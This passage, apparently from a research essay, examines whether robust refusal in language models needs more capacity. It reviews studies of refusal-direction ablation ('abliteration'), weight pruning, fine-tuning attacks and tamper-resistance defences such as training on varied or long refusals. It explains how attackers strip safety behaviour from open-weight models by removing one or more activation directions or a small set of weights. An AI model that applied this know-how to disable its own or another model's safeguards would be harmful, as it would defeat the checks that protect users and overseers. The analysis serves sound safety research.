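Four equally active features give *F* = 4, while one feature with nearly all the activity gives an *F* close to 1. Across several kinds of network and three image datasets, adversarial training increased *F* when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity. It reduced *F* when the task was complex or the network was small. If this holds generally, networks drop features when they lack capacity, and Elimadi's networks had very little, with 20 dimensions for 100 features.

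The number of directions that activations use can also rise. In *The Easy Path to Robustness*, Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied the 512-dimensional last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network. In an ordinary network, 12 perpendicular directions accounted for 95% of the variance in activations, compared with 143 in an adversarially trained one. They conclude that the robust model uses more of its parameters, but they measured activations, which don't show how many parameters produced them. The ordinary network's number may be low only because it gathers each class into a tight cluster. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and ten cluster centres differ along at most nine directions. A network with looser clusters would need more directions even if the extra ones did not improve robustness.

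Another measure counts the directions in weight space along which a small change noticeably affects the loss. *Complexity Matters* (Khachaturov and Mullins, 2024) found that this number was lower in robust networks. Training that prepares a network for changes to its weights, sometimes with extra data, lowered the number by an average of 19% to 31% compared with ordinary training, depending on the network and training method. Khachaturov and Mullins say their results do not establish that the lower number causes robustness.

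So whether the second premise holds in real networks depends on which dimensions are measured. Adversarial training can make a CIFAR-10 classifier's accepted sets lower-dimensional while increasing the number of directions its last hidden layer uses about twelvefold.

### Counting conditions

Robust networks needed more parameters than ordinary ones in some experiments, yet they stored fewer features in the toy models and accepted a lower-dimensional set of inputs on CIFAR-10. Gorton and Lewis offer an explanation for the smaller number of features. Superposition lets a small network perform some of the computation of a larger one, so a network that has to avoid interference must either drop features or grow.

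For the accepted set, we suggest another explanation, which nobody has tested. A robust network may need more parameters because it has more conditions to enforce before it accepts a picture. Each independent condition on a set of points removes one dimension. In ordinary space, for example, one equation leaves a plane and two leave a line. So an accepted set with 250 dimensions out of 3,072 meets about 2,800 independent conditions, while one with 3,060 dimensions meets only 12. The true number for the second set is probably even lower, since pure noise would appear to meet about 9.

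Each of these conditions requires the picture to stay within a narrow range along some direction. The conditions cannot be exact equations, because a network that is 91% confident about a picture will also accept every picture that differs from it by a small enough amount in any direction. Strictly speaking, the accepted set therefore has all 3,072 dimensions.

Checking many directions could use up a model's capacity. Checking one direction in a CIFAR-10 picture takes 3,072 weights, one for each colour value. By a rough calculation, checking 12 unrelated directions separately would take about 37,000 weights, and checking 2,800 would take about 8.6 million.

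Results from Fort and colleagues give this explanation some indirect support. When they averaged the predictions of several separately trained networks, the accepted sets lost dimensions, and for small groups the number lost was roughly proportional to the number of networks. The group as a whole has to accept a picture, so the conditions of the individual networks seem to add up, as do their parameters. The explanation also fits the network that memorised shuffled labels, because memorising takes capacity and that network's accepted sets had fewer dimensions. But wider networks had accepted sets with more dimensions, so extra capacity alone does not make a network enforce more conditions.

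A large number of conditions can be easy to check. Requiring every pixel to resemble its neighbours imposes thousands of conditions, but a single small filter can check them all by moving across the picture. How hard the conditions are to check depends on how varied and complicated they are, which can't be determined from the dimension of the accepted set.

The participation ratio may also overstate the number of conditions, because it falls when a set becomes much wider in a few directions, even if it becomes no narrower in the others. If the samples kept all the variation of the original noise and gained an equal amount in total along just 60 directions, their participation ratio would be about 227. That is close to the figure for the most robust networks, although no direction would have become more restricted. But Salvatore and colleagues report that the accepted sets of robust networks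 are compressed in some directions, so at least part of the drop probably reflects real conditions. It is therefore best to treat 2,800 as an upper estimate.

### Conditions, directions and refusal

The closest equivalent for a language model would be the set of prompts that it confidently treats as safe to answer. Nobody has measured this set's dimension, and the method for images does not transfer directly because tokens, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. If the explanation above also holds for text, a model that reliably recognises disguised harmful requests would have to check many conditions before answering, which might take up a substantial share of its capacity.

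Refusal could depend on thousands of checks without occupying many directions in the model's activations, because the combined result of those checks could still pass along a single direction that ablation removes. Conversely, a model could carry a refusal signal along ten separate directions that each respond only to the word "bomb". Removing one direction would leave the other nine, but a user could get past all ten by choosing a different word.

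Reducing superposition could make tampering easier. In the example with three features in two dimensions, removing the third feature's direction, (0.71, 0.71), turns the first feature's direction into (0.5, −0.5) and the second's into (−0.5, 0.5). These directions are opposite, so the two features cancel when they are equally strong, and the network can no longer separate them. If the third feature had a direction perpendicular to the other two, removing it would leave them intact. Similarly, a refusal feature that interferes with nothing else would be harder to disturb through the prompt, but someone with access to the weights could remove it without harming the model's other abilities.

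## Whether refusal is brittle because it is low-dimensional

The third premise of the inference claims that refusal occupies few dimensions and that this is why people can remove it so easily. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second, because refusal might be just as easy to remove if a model spread it over more dimensions.

### How many directions control refusal

The idea that refusal is one-dimensional goes back to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), a study of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the team averaged the activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, and took the difference as a candidate refusal direction. They did this at many points in the model and kept the candidate that worked best on other prompts. Ablating that direction sharply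 reduced refusals on 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which the models otherwise refused. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too, and one declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

These experiments show that one direction can switch refusal on and off, but some of the results suggest that refusal is not confined to that direction. After a permanent version of the edit, Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of the harmful requests in a standard test, but with only 22.6% when the developer's default instructions preceded each request. The 70-billion-parameter version complied with 62.9% without those instructions and 4.4% with them. The models apparently had some way to refuse without the direction, although the instructions offer no real protection because anyone who has the weights can leave them out.

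Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for other directions that control refusal. Their method starts from a random direction and adjusts it until removing it makes the model answer harmful requests, adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it barely affects replies to harmless requests. They then searched for cones, which contain every combination of a few perpendicular directions with no negative weights, and in which every direction should control refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. With each added dimension, more of the directions in the cone controlled refusal poorly, and in the Qwen2.5 family this happened at fewer dimensions in smaller models.

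The search for a cone selects directions whose removal is enough to stop refusal, so a larger cone gives an attacker more directions to choose from. The directions in a five-dimensional cone are not five backups, because removing one backup would leave refusal in place. They may also be less separate than they look. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction could weaken another in later layers, even when the two were perpendicular.

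They therefore looked for independent directions, where removing one does not change how strongly the others appear in the activations at any layer. They found several, although each additional one was less effective on its own. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together made the model answer more harmful requests, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference-in-averages direction. Combining several difference-in-averages directions from different layers did not produce a similar improvement. This is good evidence that refusal has more than one part. However, the search used the same target replies for every direction, so it may have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal.

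Different kinds of refusal have different directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories included hate speech, help with crimes, requests too vague to answer, and requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

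Adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect. At the strength that Joad and colleagues report for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of harmless ones. Lower strengths produced much the same pattern, which matters because refusal rates this close to 100% could hide differences between directions. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals. For example, the direction for vague requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the one for requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it is not human.

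Removing the directions gave a less uniform result. On a pool of prompts from all the categories, removing the direction for one category reversed at most 14% of refusals in Gemma and 39% in Llama 3. In Qwen it reversed between 1% and 74%, depending on the category. But removing a single direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 81% of refusals in Gemma, 70% in Llama 3 and 87% in Qwen. Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to break the activations down into features. They found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a longer list specific to certain topics or styles. The mixed direction presumably works because it captures the common core.

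Labunets measured the stable rank of refusal in OLMo 2 1B, which has 2,048 activations per token. For sets of 60 harmful prompts, the differences between their activations and the average harmless activation had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3. This mainly means that the shift shared by all harmful prompts is large compared with the variation around it. The activation studies are consistent with one strong shared component and several weaker ones, so refusal is low-dimensional but probably not one-dimensional.

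### Refusal in the weights

A behaviour that depends on few directions in the activations may still depend on many weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored each weight in two Llama-2 chat models by how much it mattered for refusals and, separately, for ordinary replies. They then selected the weights that mattered only for refusals. These made up less than 3% of the total, but setting them to zero raised the share of harmful requests that the 7-billion-parameter model answered from 0% to over 90%. Its average accuracy on six ordinary tasks fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions in each weight matrix had a similar effect.

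Three per cent of that model is still about 200 million weights, and it covers only the part of refusal that an attacker can remove with little damage to the model's other abilities. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest refusal scores without sparing those needed for ordinary replies, average accuracy fell to about 35%. Refusal evidently relies on many of the same weights as the model's other abilities, including understanding a request and writing a sentence.

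Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions in the weights that serve only safety, and found none. In five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters, they compared the weights before and after alignment training to find the directions in which they had changed most. They then fine-tuned each aligned model on either mathematics problems or harmful replies, and kept only the part of the resulting weight change along those directions. Depending on the data, this part improved mathematical ability or increased harmfulness more than an equally large part along random directions did. When a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, removing that part reduced harmfulness and mathematical ability together.

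They also compared activations for harmful prompts and mathematics problems. The main directions of the two sets overlapped more than they would by chance, and two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped no more with each other than with the mathematics problems.

These findings are compatible with a refusal direction that is easy to remove. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the directions that had the largest changes or the most variation, but a direction along which activations vary little can still control refusal. Wei and colleagues found their separable 3% by excluding weights that ordinary replies need. Safety training seems to change many of the same directions as other training, but part of refusal remains separable.

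Wei and colleagues found that freezing the weights most important for refusal protected it only against very light fine-tuning. They froze these weights and fine-tuned the rest on harmless examples. After 100 examples, the model answered 94% of harmful requests with no weights frozen, 94% with the top 48% frozen and 89% with the top 67% frozen. With ten examples, freezing the top 67% reduced the figure from 53% to 23%. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism. Refusal's dependence on a small, separable set of weights can therefore explain why deleting those weights removes it, but not why fine-tuning does.

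### How repeated openings concentrate refusal

Labunets suggests that the dominant direction arises because refusals in training data often begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". Training therefore pushes the activations for many different harmful prompts in the same direction.

The push comes from the loss on the first token of the reply. To score each possible token, the model multiplies its final activation *h* by a list of weights that belongs to that token. If the training reply starts with token *r*, the gradient of the loss with respect to *h* is

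$$\nabla_h\,\ell \;=\; Wp - w_r$$

Here *w*ᵣ is the list of weights for token *r*, the columns of *W* are the lists for all tokens, and *p* contains the model's current probability for each token. *Wp* is therefore the average of all the lists, weighted by probability. Training moves the activation against the gradient, towards *w*ᵣ and away from this average. If every refusal starts with "I", every harmful prompt pulls towards the same *w*ᵣ. The pulls differ only through *Wp*, which depends on the model's current predictions for each prompt.

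A short lemma measures how concentrated the targets are. Take a table with one row for each of *N* training refusals and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Put a 1 in the column of the token that starts the refusal and a 0 everywhere else. If token *k* starts *cₖ* of the refusals, the stable rank of this target matrix *E* is

$$\mathrm{sr}(E)=\frac{N}{\max_k c_k}=\frac{1}{\text{frequency of the commonest opening}}$$

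Each reply has only one first token, so the columns for different tokens are perpendicular and the singular values are the column lengths, √*cₖ*. Their squares add up to *N*, and the largest square is the count of the most common first token, so the stable rank is *N* divided by that count. If all 80 refusals in a dataset share a first token, the stable rank is 1. If 16 first tokens are equally common, each appears five times and the stable rank is 16. If one first token accounts for half the refusals, the stable rank is 2, however varied the other half is.

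The lemma covers only the training targets, so the model's predictions and weights could still cancel the effect before it reaches the activations. To check this, Labunets paired the same 80 harmful prompts with refusals that had between 1 and 16 different openings, and calculated the gradients without training the model. More varied openings generally raised the stable rank of the gradients, though the increase soon levelled off at the last layer. At layer 7, in the middle of the model, the stable rank was on average 2.3 times as high as at the last layer. A theorem limits how much the stable rank can change between layers if all prompts pass through the same well-behaved linear map, but in a real model the map differs from prompt to prompt, so the evidence here comes from the measurement rather than the theorem.

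Labunets also took one very small training step on each prompt separately and recorded how the activations moved. The average movement at layer 7 pointed partly along the existing refusal direction when the training replies were refusals, and the opposite way when they were harmful answers or random English words. For refusals, the stable rank of these movements was close to that of the refusal differences in the finished model. This makes it plausible that repeated openings helped create the dominant direction. However, the analysis covers only supervised fine-tuning and the first token of each reply, and developers usually go on to train models with other methods.

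### Ablation after training on varied refusals

If concentration makes refusal easy to remove, ablation should work less well on a model whose refusals are less concentrated. Labunets first looked for this pattern in a model without further training, using nine sets of 80 harmful prompts from a dataset that pairs each prompt with a refusal. The refusals in each set had between 1 and 16 different openings. With more openings, the model's activations had a higher stable rank and ablation reduced refusals slightly less.

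This result is weak evidence about openings. The model was the same throughout, so the dataset's replies could not have changed its activations. The sets differed in their prompts, and the sets with more varied replies may have covered more varied requests. The model's own refusals also had much less varied openings than the replies in the dataset.

A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the prompts fixed and changing the training. Labunets took 40 harmless chemistry questions that OLMo 2 1B would normally answer and paired them with refusals that used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, each about equally often. With 16 openings, at least one must appear three times, so the stable rank of the target matrix is at most 40/3, or about 13.3. Labunets fine-tuned a separate model on each of the five datasets. To compare the models fairly, Labunets used the first checkpoint at which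 each refused at least 60% of the questions.

At these matched checkpoints, models trained on more openings had a higher stable rank, mainly in the middle and later layers, and ablation removed fewer of their refusals. Labunets also followed two of the models throughout training. The largest drop in refusal rate after ablation was 55 percentage points (22 of 40 questions) for the model trained on 8 openings and 37.5 points (15 of 40) for the one trained on 16.

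This is the most direct evidence that concentration causes brittleness, because the training data differed only in the refusals. But it comes from one small model, and the gap between the two trajectories is seven questions. The questions were harmless, so the model was learning to refuse chemistry rather than to recognise danger. The models also needed different numbers of training steps to reach the 60% refusal rate. The attack removed only one direction, calculated from the same questions used to test it. Labunets left removing several directions to future work.

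Other results from the same study show that the effect of ablation does not depend on stable rank alone. In the two models followed throughout training, the effect peaked and then declined, although the openings in the data stayed the same. Labunets also compared the versions of OLMo 2 that its developer released after successive stages of training. The supervised fine-tuned version had about the same stable rank as the later ones, but ablation removed substantially fewer of its refusals. These versions differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot identify the reason.

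### Longer refusals

*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect. "Abliteration" is a nickname for direction ablation made permanent in the weights. The team fine-tuned three chat models on 5,711 ordinary prompts with helpful answers and 4,289 harmful prompts with long refusals, each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason. They then calculated candidate refusal directions for each model and removed the one that reduced refusals most while leaving at least 70% of replies coherent. MMLU in the table is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

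| Model | Refusals before and after ablation | MMLU before and after | Coherent replies after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, original | 100% → 20.7% | 47.5 → 46.8 | 100% |
| Llama-2 7B, long refusals | 100% → 92.7% | 46.4 → 41.8 | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 93.1% → 15.1% | 65.6 → 64.0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, long refusals | 100% → 90.9% | 65.0 → 64.5 | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, original | 93.8% → 13.6% | 60.9 → 59.6 | 100% |
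| Qwen2.5 1.5B, long refusals | 100% → 96.7% | 59.6 → 54.4 | 96.2% |

Ablation reduced refusals by 78 to 80 points in the original models but by at most about 9 points in the retrained models. It damaged general abilities more in two of the three retrained models than in their originals. The smallest retrained model also became much worse at predicting ordinary text. The retrained 3-billion-parameter model's MMLU score fell slightly less than the original's.

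Abu Shairah and colleagues think that long refusals disperse the safety signal over many dimensions, but they did not measure how many dimensions it occupies. They measured the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, and found that ablation reduced it less in the retrained models. In the original Llama-2 7B, ablation left 74% of this distance and only 21% of refusals. In the retrained version, it left 82% of the distance and 93% of refusals. The 8-point difference in distance is unlikely to explain the 72-point difference in refusals.

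The theory about openings suggests one possible explanation, which is that varied first words make the training targets less concentrated. A refusal that begins with an overview of email spoofing, for example, has different first words from one that begins with an overview of shoplifting. But the retrained models were also trained on thousands more refusals than the originals. Comparing them with models trained on short refusals to the same prompts would separate the two effects.

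Timing may also matter. The attack calculates its direction from activations at the end of the prompt, when an ordinary model is about to write "I cannot". A model that has learned to start with a neutral overview may not produce its refusal signal until several sentences later, so the attack could be using activations from the wrong point. The scoring may also make the retrained models look more robust than they are. The judge classified replies as safe or unsafe, so a reply that gave only the harmless overview, or made no sense, could count as a refusal.

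### Protection or a narrow test

Both training experiments can be interpreted in two ways. Spreading refusal over more dimensions may protect it against attacks in general, or only against attacks that remove a single direction.

Suppose harmful prompts produce signals along two perpendicular directions. If every harmful prompt produces both signals equally, its activations are (0.71, 0.71), and removing that direction leaves (0, 0). The stable rank is 1 even though two signals are present. Now suppose that half the prompts produce (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1), which gives a stable rank of 2. The average still points along (0.71, 0.71), but removing that direction turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), which keeps half of the original signal. With 16 equally common signals, each on its own direction, removing the average direction would leave about 94% of each.

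So a higher stable rank can protect refusal against removal of the average direction, unless later layers add the signals together, as the classifier that averages weak features does. Then signals of 0.5 and −0.5 cancel, and removing the average direction still eliminates refusal.

An attacker who removes both directions leaves no signal, however later layers use it. Even with 16 signals, removing all their directions would leave 2,032 of OLMo's 2,048 dimensions untouched. Extra dimensions would therefore give the attacker more directions to find, but they would be a lasting obstacle only if they were hard to find or if removing them damaged the model.

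Existing evidence suggests that finding several directions is feasible. In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues found enough independent directions to do better than the usual one. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *INSEP* that long refusals have been tested only against the standard one-direction attack, and that another defence withstood the removal of one direction but broke when several were removed. Even when a one-direction attack fails, several directions may not be necessary. Joad and colleagues found that directions from single categories usually worked poorly, but a single direction from a better mixture of prompts removed most refusals.

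The damage to general abilities is the best argument that the protection is real, because an attacker gains less from removing refusal if doing so also makes the model incoherent or less knowledgeable. But the damage depends on how carefully the attacker chooses the direction. On a test of truthfulness, the directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found by search did about 40% less damage on average than the direction given by the difference between averages. A careful search might also reduce the damage to models trained on long refusals.

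As with superposition, the damage from removing refusal also depends on how much refusal overlaps with the model's other abilities. Removing one direction that refusal shares with those abilities could damage the model more than removing ten that serve refusal alone. Wei and colleagues suggest making the safety-critical parts of a model hard to isolate, which is a different aim from making them numerous.

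Other features are low-dimensional too. Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work that found directions for truth, humour, sentiment and topic, and researchers have used some of these directions to steer a model's output. Models may often represent simple distinctions this way, so a dominant refusal direction is not by itself evidence that safety training used too little capacity.

A better test would be to train models that differ only in how concentrated their refusals are. An attacker would then search each model for the most effective set of one, two, four or more directions, and measure how much ability the model loses with each set. Spreading refusal across more directions would protect the model if the attacker needed many more directions to stop it refusing, or if the model became useless before it stopped. If a few more directions were enough and the model stayed capable, the protection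 would only work against attacks on a single direction.

Even if this protection is real, it would not show that robust refusal needs a larger model. Labunets raised the stable rank of refusal without adding parameters, and the models trained on long refusals also kept their original size. Larger Qwen2.5 models support refusal cones with more dimensions, but a cone contains directions whose removal stops refusal, so its dimension does not measure how much capacity a durable safeguard would need.

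## Whether results about inputs apply to changed weights

The evidence on how much capacity robustness needs comes mostly from classifiers whose inputs change while their weights stay fixed. It is relevant to tampering only if the fourth premise is true, that results about changed inputs also apply to changed weights. The two attacks are similar enough that Tamirisa and colleagues could adapt a training method from one to the other, but a theorem about changed inputs applies to changed weights only if its proof also works for weights.

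### Sensitivity to inputs and to weights

The law of robustness bounds how steeply a model's output changes with its input *x*. The proof also needs a limit on how steeply the output changes with the weights. Bubeck and Sellke write this limit as *J*: if two settings of the weights are a distance *r* apart, the two resulting functions differ by at most *J* × *r* at any input. The full form of the theorem is

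$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\ge\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma\sqrt{Cc}}\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p\,\log\left(1+60WJ/\varepsilon\right)+\log(4/\delta)}}$$

where *W* is the width of the range of allowed weights, *C* is a constant, *c* comes from the isoperimetry condition and δ is the small chance that the bound fails.

*J* appears only inside a logarithm, so its size has little effect on the bound. Suppose 60*WJ*/ε is one million, which makes the logarithm about 14. If *J* were a million times larger, the logarithm would be about 28 and the bound would fall by a factor of only 1.4. For a network with ten layers and a million weights, none larger than 1, the general estimate of *J* is about 10⁶⁰ times the size of the inputs. Even that weakens the bound only by a factor of about 12. The theorem therefore places almost no limit on *J*, and a model can be smooth in its inputs even if a tiny change to its weights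 greatly changes its outputs.

The function *f*(*x*) = *a*·*b*·*x* is a minimal example. With *a* = 1000 and *b* = 0.001, its slope in *x* is 1, and adding 0.001 to *b* doubles the slope. With *a* = *b* = 1, the function is the same, but the same addition barely changes the slope. The two versions also respond differently to retraining. Suppose someone wants a slope of 2 and uses gradient descent to reduce the error ½(*abx* − 2)² at the single input *x* = 1.

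| | *a* = 1, *b* = 1 | *a* = 1000, *b* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope in *x* | 1 | 1 |
| Slope after adding 0.001 to *b* | 1.001 | 2 |
| Retraining with step size 0.1 | within 1% of the target after 10 steps | diverges |
| Retraining with step size 0.000001 | slope 1.000002 after one step | slope 2 after one step |

No test that only feeds in inputs can distinguish the two versions, but one of them either cannot be retrained or can be retrained immediately, depending on the step size.

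Language models contain many weights that can be rescaled in this way. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) compared two models with 6.9 billion parameters, one trained on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology and the other on unfiltered data. As released, the filtered model needed a median of 150 updates to reach 60% training accuracy on a test of hazardous biology, compared with 125 for the unfiltered one. A rescaling that left the unfiltered model's outputs unchanged raised its figure to 225, and another rescaling raised the filtered model's figure to match. These experiments are small, with three runs per setting and at most 293 updates, but they show that the speed of retraining can depend on something that isn't visible in a model's outputs.

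Rosati and colleagues derive a general limit from this. If a guarantee that retraining takes at least *k* updates rests only on a property that rescaling leaves unchanged, it must hold for every rescaled version of the model. So *k* cannot exceed the number of updates needed to retrain the fastest version. They apply the argument to measures of information, but it covers any unchanged property. Rescaling does not change the Lipschitz constant in *x*, robust accuracy, the number of parameters or the dimension of the accepted set. None of these can guarantee tamper resistance by itself unless every rescaled version of the model is slow to retrain, though they might still correlate with it in practice.

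### From weight changes to input changes

Robustness to weight changes has been proven to imply robustness to some input changes, but this does not prove the reverse. A language model first multiplies its input by a weight matrix, so a suitable change to the matrix has the same effect as a change to the input. In the example with *a* = 1000, adding 0.001 to *b* has the same effect at *x* = 1 as moving *x* from 1 to 2. A model that withstands every weight change up to some size must therefore also withstand the matching input changes.

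*Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses this link to bound the effect of replacing tokens in a prompt. For the chat model Qwen2.5 7B, the bound covers little more than trivial replacements, such as one rarely used symbol for another or a word with and without the space before it. The link doesn't hold in reverse, because an attacker can change weights in any layer, and most such changes don't correspond to any change in the input.

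Experiments on image classifiers suggest that the two kinds of robustness can also conflict. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that training with perturbed weights helps a network learn robust features. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) finds that small weight perturbations during adversarial training improved robustness to changed inputs, but large ones reduced it. The paper attributes the reduction to the network diverting capacity to withstand the weight changes. If so, tamper resistance would use up capacity, as the inference predicts. But heavy noise can also simply make training less effective, so the drop alone does not show that capacity is the cause.

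### Limits on retraining

Attackers also face different kinds of limits in the two settings. An attack on a picture may change it only by a fixed amount, so the defender knows the full set of allowed pictures in advance. Someone who retrains a model has a goal, some data and a limited number of training steps, but usually no limit on how far the weights may move, which depends on the training.

A limit on distance would not separate harmful from harmless training anyway, because harmless training can move the weights further. Chen and colleagues found that ten steps of training on harmful data moved the weights of Qwen2.5 7B by 26.9. One pass through Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, moved them by 37.9 or 100.9, depending on the learning rate. The researchers also measured a distance of 152 between the standard model and the developer's own version for long documents.

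A company that runs its own fine-tuning service can limit how far the weights move from those of the aligned model. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) analyses this case. People who have downloaded a model can ignore any such limit, and researchers have not agreed on a standard attack budget for them. Hossain and colleagues found that studies of tamper resistance differ in their attacks, their assumptions about the attacker and their measures of success.

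An attack on an image succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer for that image, but a tampered language model has to give useful answers to many new prompts. This difference favours the defender, because a change that only breaks the model is of little use to the attacker.

### Curvature and the fourth-power law

Some researchers have developed theories for changed weights directly. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, try to explain why fine-tuning on harmless data, such as mathematics problems, weakens refusals. They measure a skill such as refusal by the probability the model gives to the desired replies. After a small weight change Δθ, the loss of that skill is about

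$$\Delta u \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

Here *F* is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a small weight change in each direction. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures. By this measure, doubling a weight change in one direction quadruples its effect, and the effect is greatest where the curvature is high. Springer and colleagues propose that only *d* of the model's *n* weight directions have high curvature for alignment, with *d* much smaller than *n*.

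A random weight change barely moves the weights along these sensitive directions. It is equally likely to point in any direction, so in a model with *n* weights and *d* perpendicular sensitive directions, an average of *d*/*n* of its squared length lies along the sensitive ones. With a billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, that share is one millionth. If fine-tuning on mathematics were like a random change, it would leave refusal intact.

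Fine-tuning follows a curved path, however. Write *g* for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and ∇*g* for the matrix that describes how this gradient changes from place to place. After a short training time *t*, the weights have moved by

$$\theta(t)-\theta(0)\;=\;-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g+\dots$$

If *g* is perpendicular to the sensitive directions, the first term contributes nothing along them, but the second term still can. Let γ be the length of the part of (∇*g*)*g* that lies in the sensitive directions. The weights then move γ*t*²/2 along them. If every sensitive direction has a curvature of at least λ, the loss of the skill is at least

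$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\lambda\gamma^2t^4}{8}$$

Doubling the training time multiplies the movement by 4 and the loss by 16.

A model with two weights, *u* and *v*, can show the effect. Suppose refusal depends only on *u*, and someone fine-tunes from *u* = *v* = 0 to reduce the loss −*v* − *uv*. At the start, the loss has no slope along *u*, so training moves only *v*. As *v* grows, increasing *u* also reduces the loss, so the training path bends towards *u*. For short times *t*, *v* is about *t* and *u* is about *t*²/2. If the damage to refusal is 4*u*², it is about 0.0001 at *t* = 0.1 and 0.0016 at *t* = 0.2.

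The fourth-power law depends on several assumptions:

- The aligned model already gives the desired replies exactly the right probabilities. Springer and colleagues state that weaker conditions are enough.
- A few directions hold almost all of the curvature.
- The fine-tuning gradient is nearly perpendicular to those directions at the start.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss does push the path towards them, so γ is above zero.
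- The functions are smooth, and training follows plain gradient descent in infinitely small steps.
- Training is at an early stage, when later terms in the expansion are still small.

Under these conditions, the damage is at least about λγ²*t*⁴/8. If the gradient points partly along the sensitive directions from the start, the damage grows with *t*² instead, which is faster early on. Training a model directly on harmful answers probably produces such a gradient, so the fourth-power law describes accidental damage better than deliberate attacks.

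The experiments test only some of these assumptions. Springer and colleagues estimated *F* from 100 safe replies, in a reduced space of 4,096 dimensions, and found that its eigenvalues fall off sharply. But if each reply contributes one gradient, at most 100 eigenvalues can be above zero, so some of the fall was inevitable. They also fine-tuned two models with about 2 and 3 billion parameters on seven datasets and calculated how much each weight change overlapped with the high-curvature directions. When they trained all the weights, the overlap mostly distinguished datasets that damaged refusal from those that did not, but it failed for one dataset. It showed no clear pattern with LoRA, which uses less computation by training small added matrices instead of the full weights. They calculated the overlap from the finished weight change, so it does not reveal whether the path started perpendicular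 and then bent. They thought second-order curvature would take too much computation, and the fourth-power growth remains untested.

This theory gives the best argument so far for spreading a safeguard over many directions. For a weight change of length η, the average damage in a random direction is η²/(2*n*) times the sum of the curvatures, while the damage in the worst direction is η²/2 times the largest curvature. If one safeguard has a curvature of 1,000 in one direction and another has a curvature of 1 in each of 1,000 directions, random changes damage both equally on average. But an attacker using the worst direction has to move about 32 times as far to do the same damage to the second. However, retraining can move the weights any distance, and rescaling them can change the curvatures without changing any output. In the *a*·*b*·*x* example, the curvature of the training error along *b*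 is 1 in one version and one million in the other.

### Flatter geometry and late-layer routing

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) gives a different account of the same damage. Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B received extra refusal training until neither answered any request in a test of harmful prompts. This alignment training flattened the geometry, reducing the largest safety-related curvature about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca then made the models answer between 60% and 86% of the harmful requests.

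After this fine-tuning, the safety curvature continued to fall in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in part of the last layer. The corresponding curvature for a science quiz rose only 1.2-fold there. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests, but that fine-tuning disrupts what they call routing, the late step that turns this recognition into a refusal.

The ease of repair supports their view. Once the models had been fine-tuned on 100 examples, ten safety examples were enough to stop them from answering harmful requests. Starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced harmful answers from 86% to 35% in one version of Llama and from 60% to 2% in another. Guo and colleagues also copied the last layer's activation from the aligned model into the damaged one at the start of the reply, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal.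 That figure is weaker evidence because the last activation directly determines the scores for the first token, so copying it should restore nearly everything no matter where the damage occurred. Copying earlier activations had less effect, which is more informative.

The flattening may also have a simpler explanation. Guo and colleagues calculated curvature from the gradients for fixed refusals, using prompts from the same data as the extra refusal training. When a model is almost certain to give a particular reply, the gradient for that reply is close to zero, and so is the curvature calculated from it. The hundredfold drop may therefore mainly mean that the model had learned those refusals well. The rise in the last layer may partly mean that it had become less certain of them.

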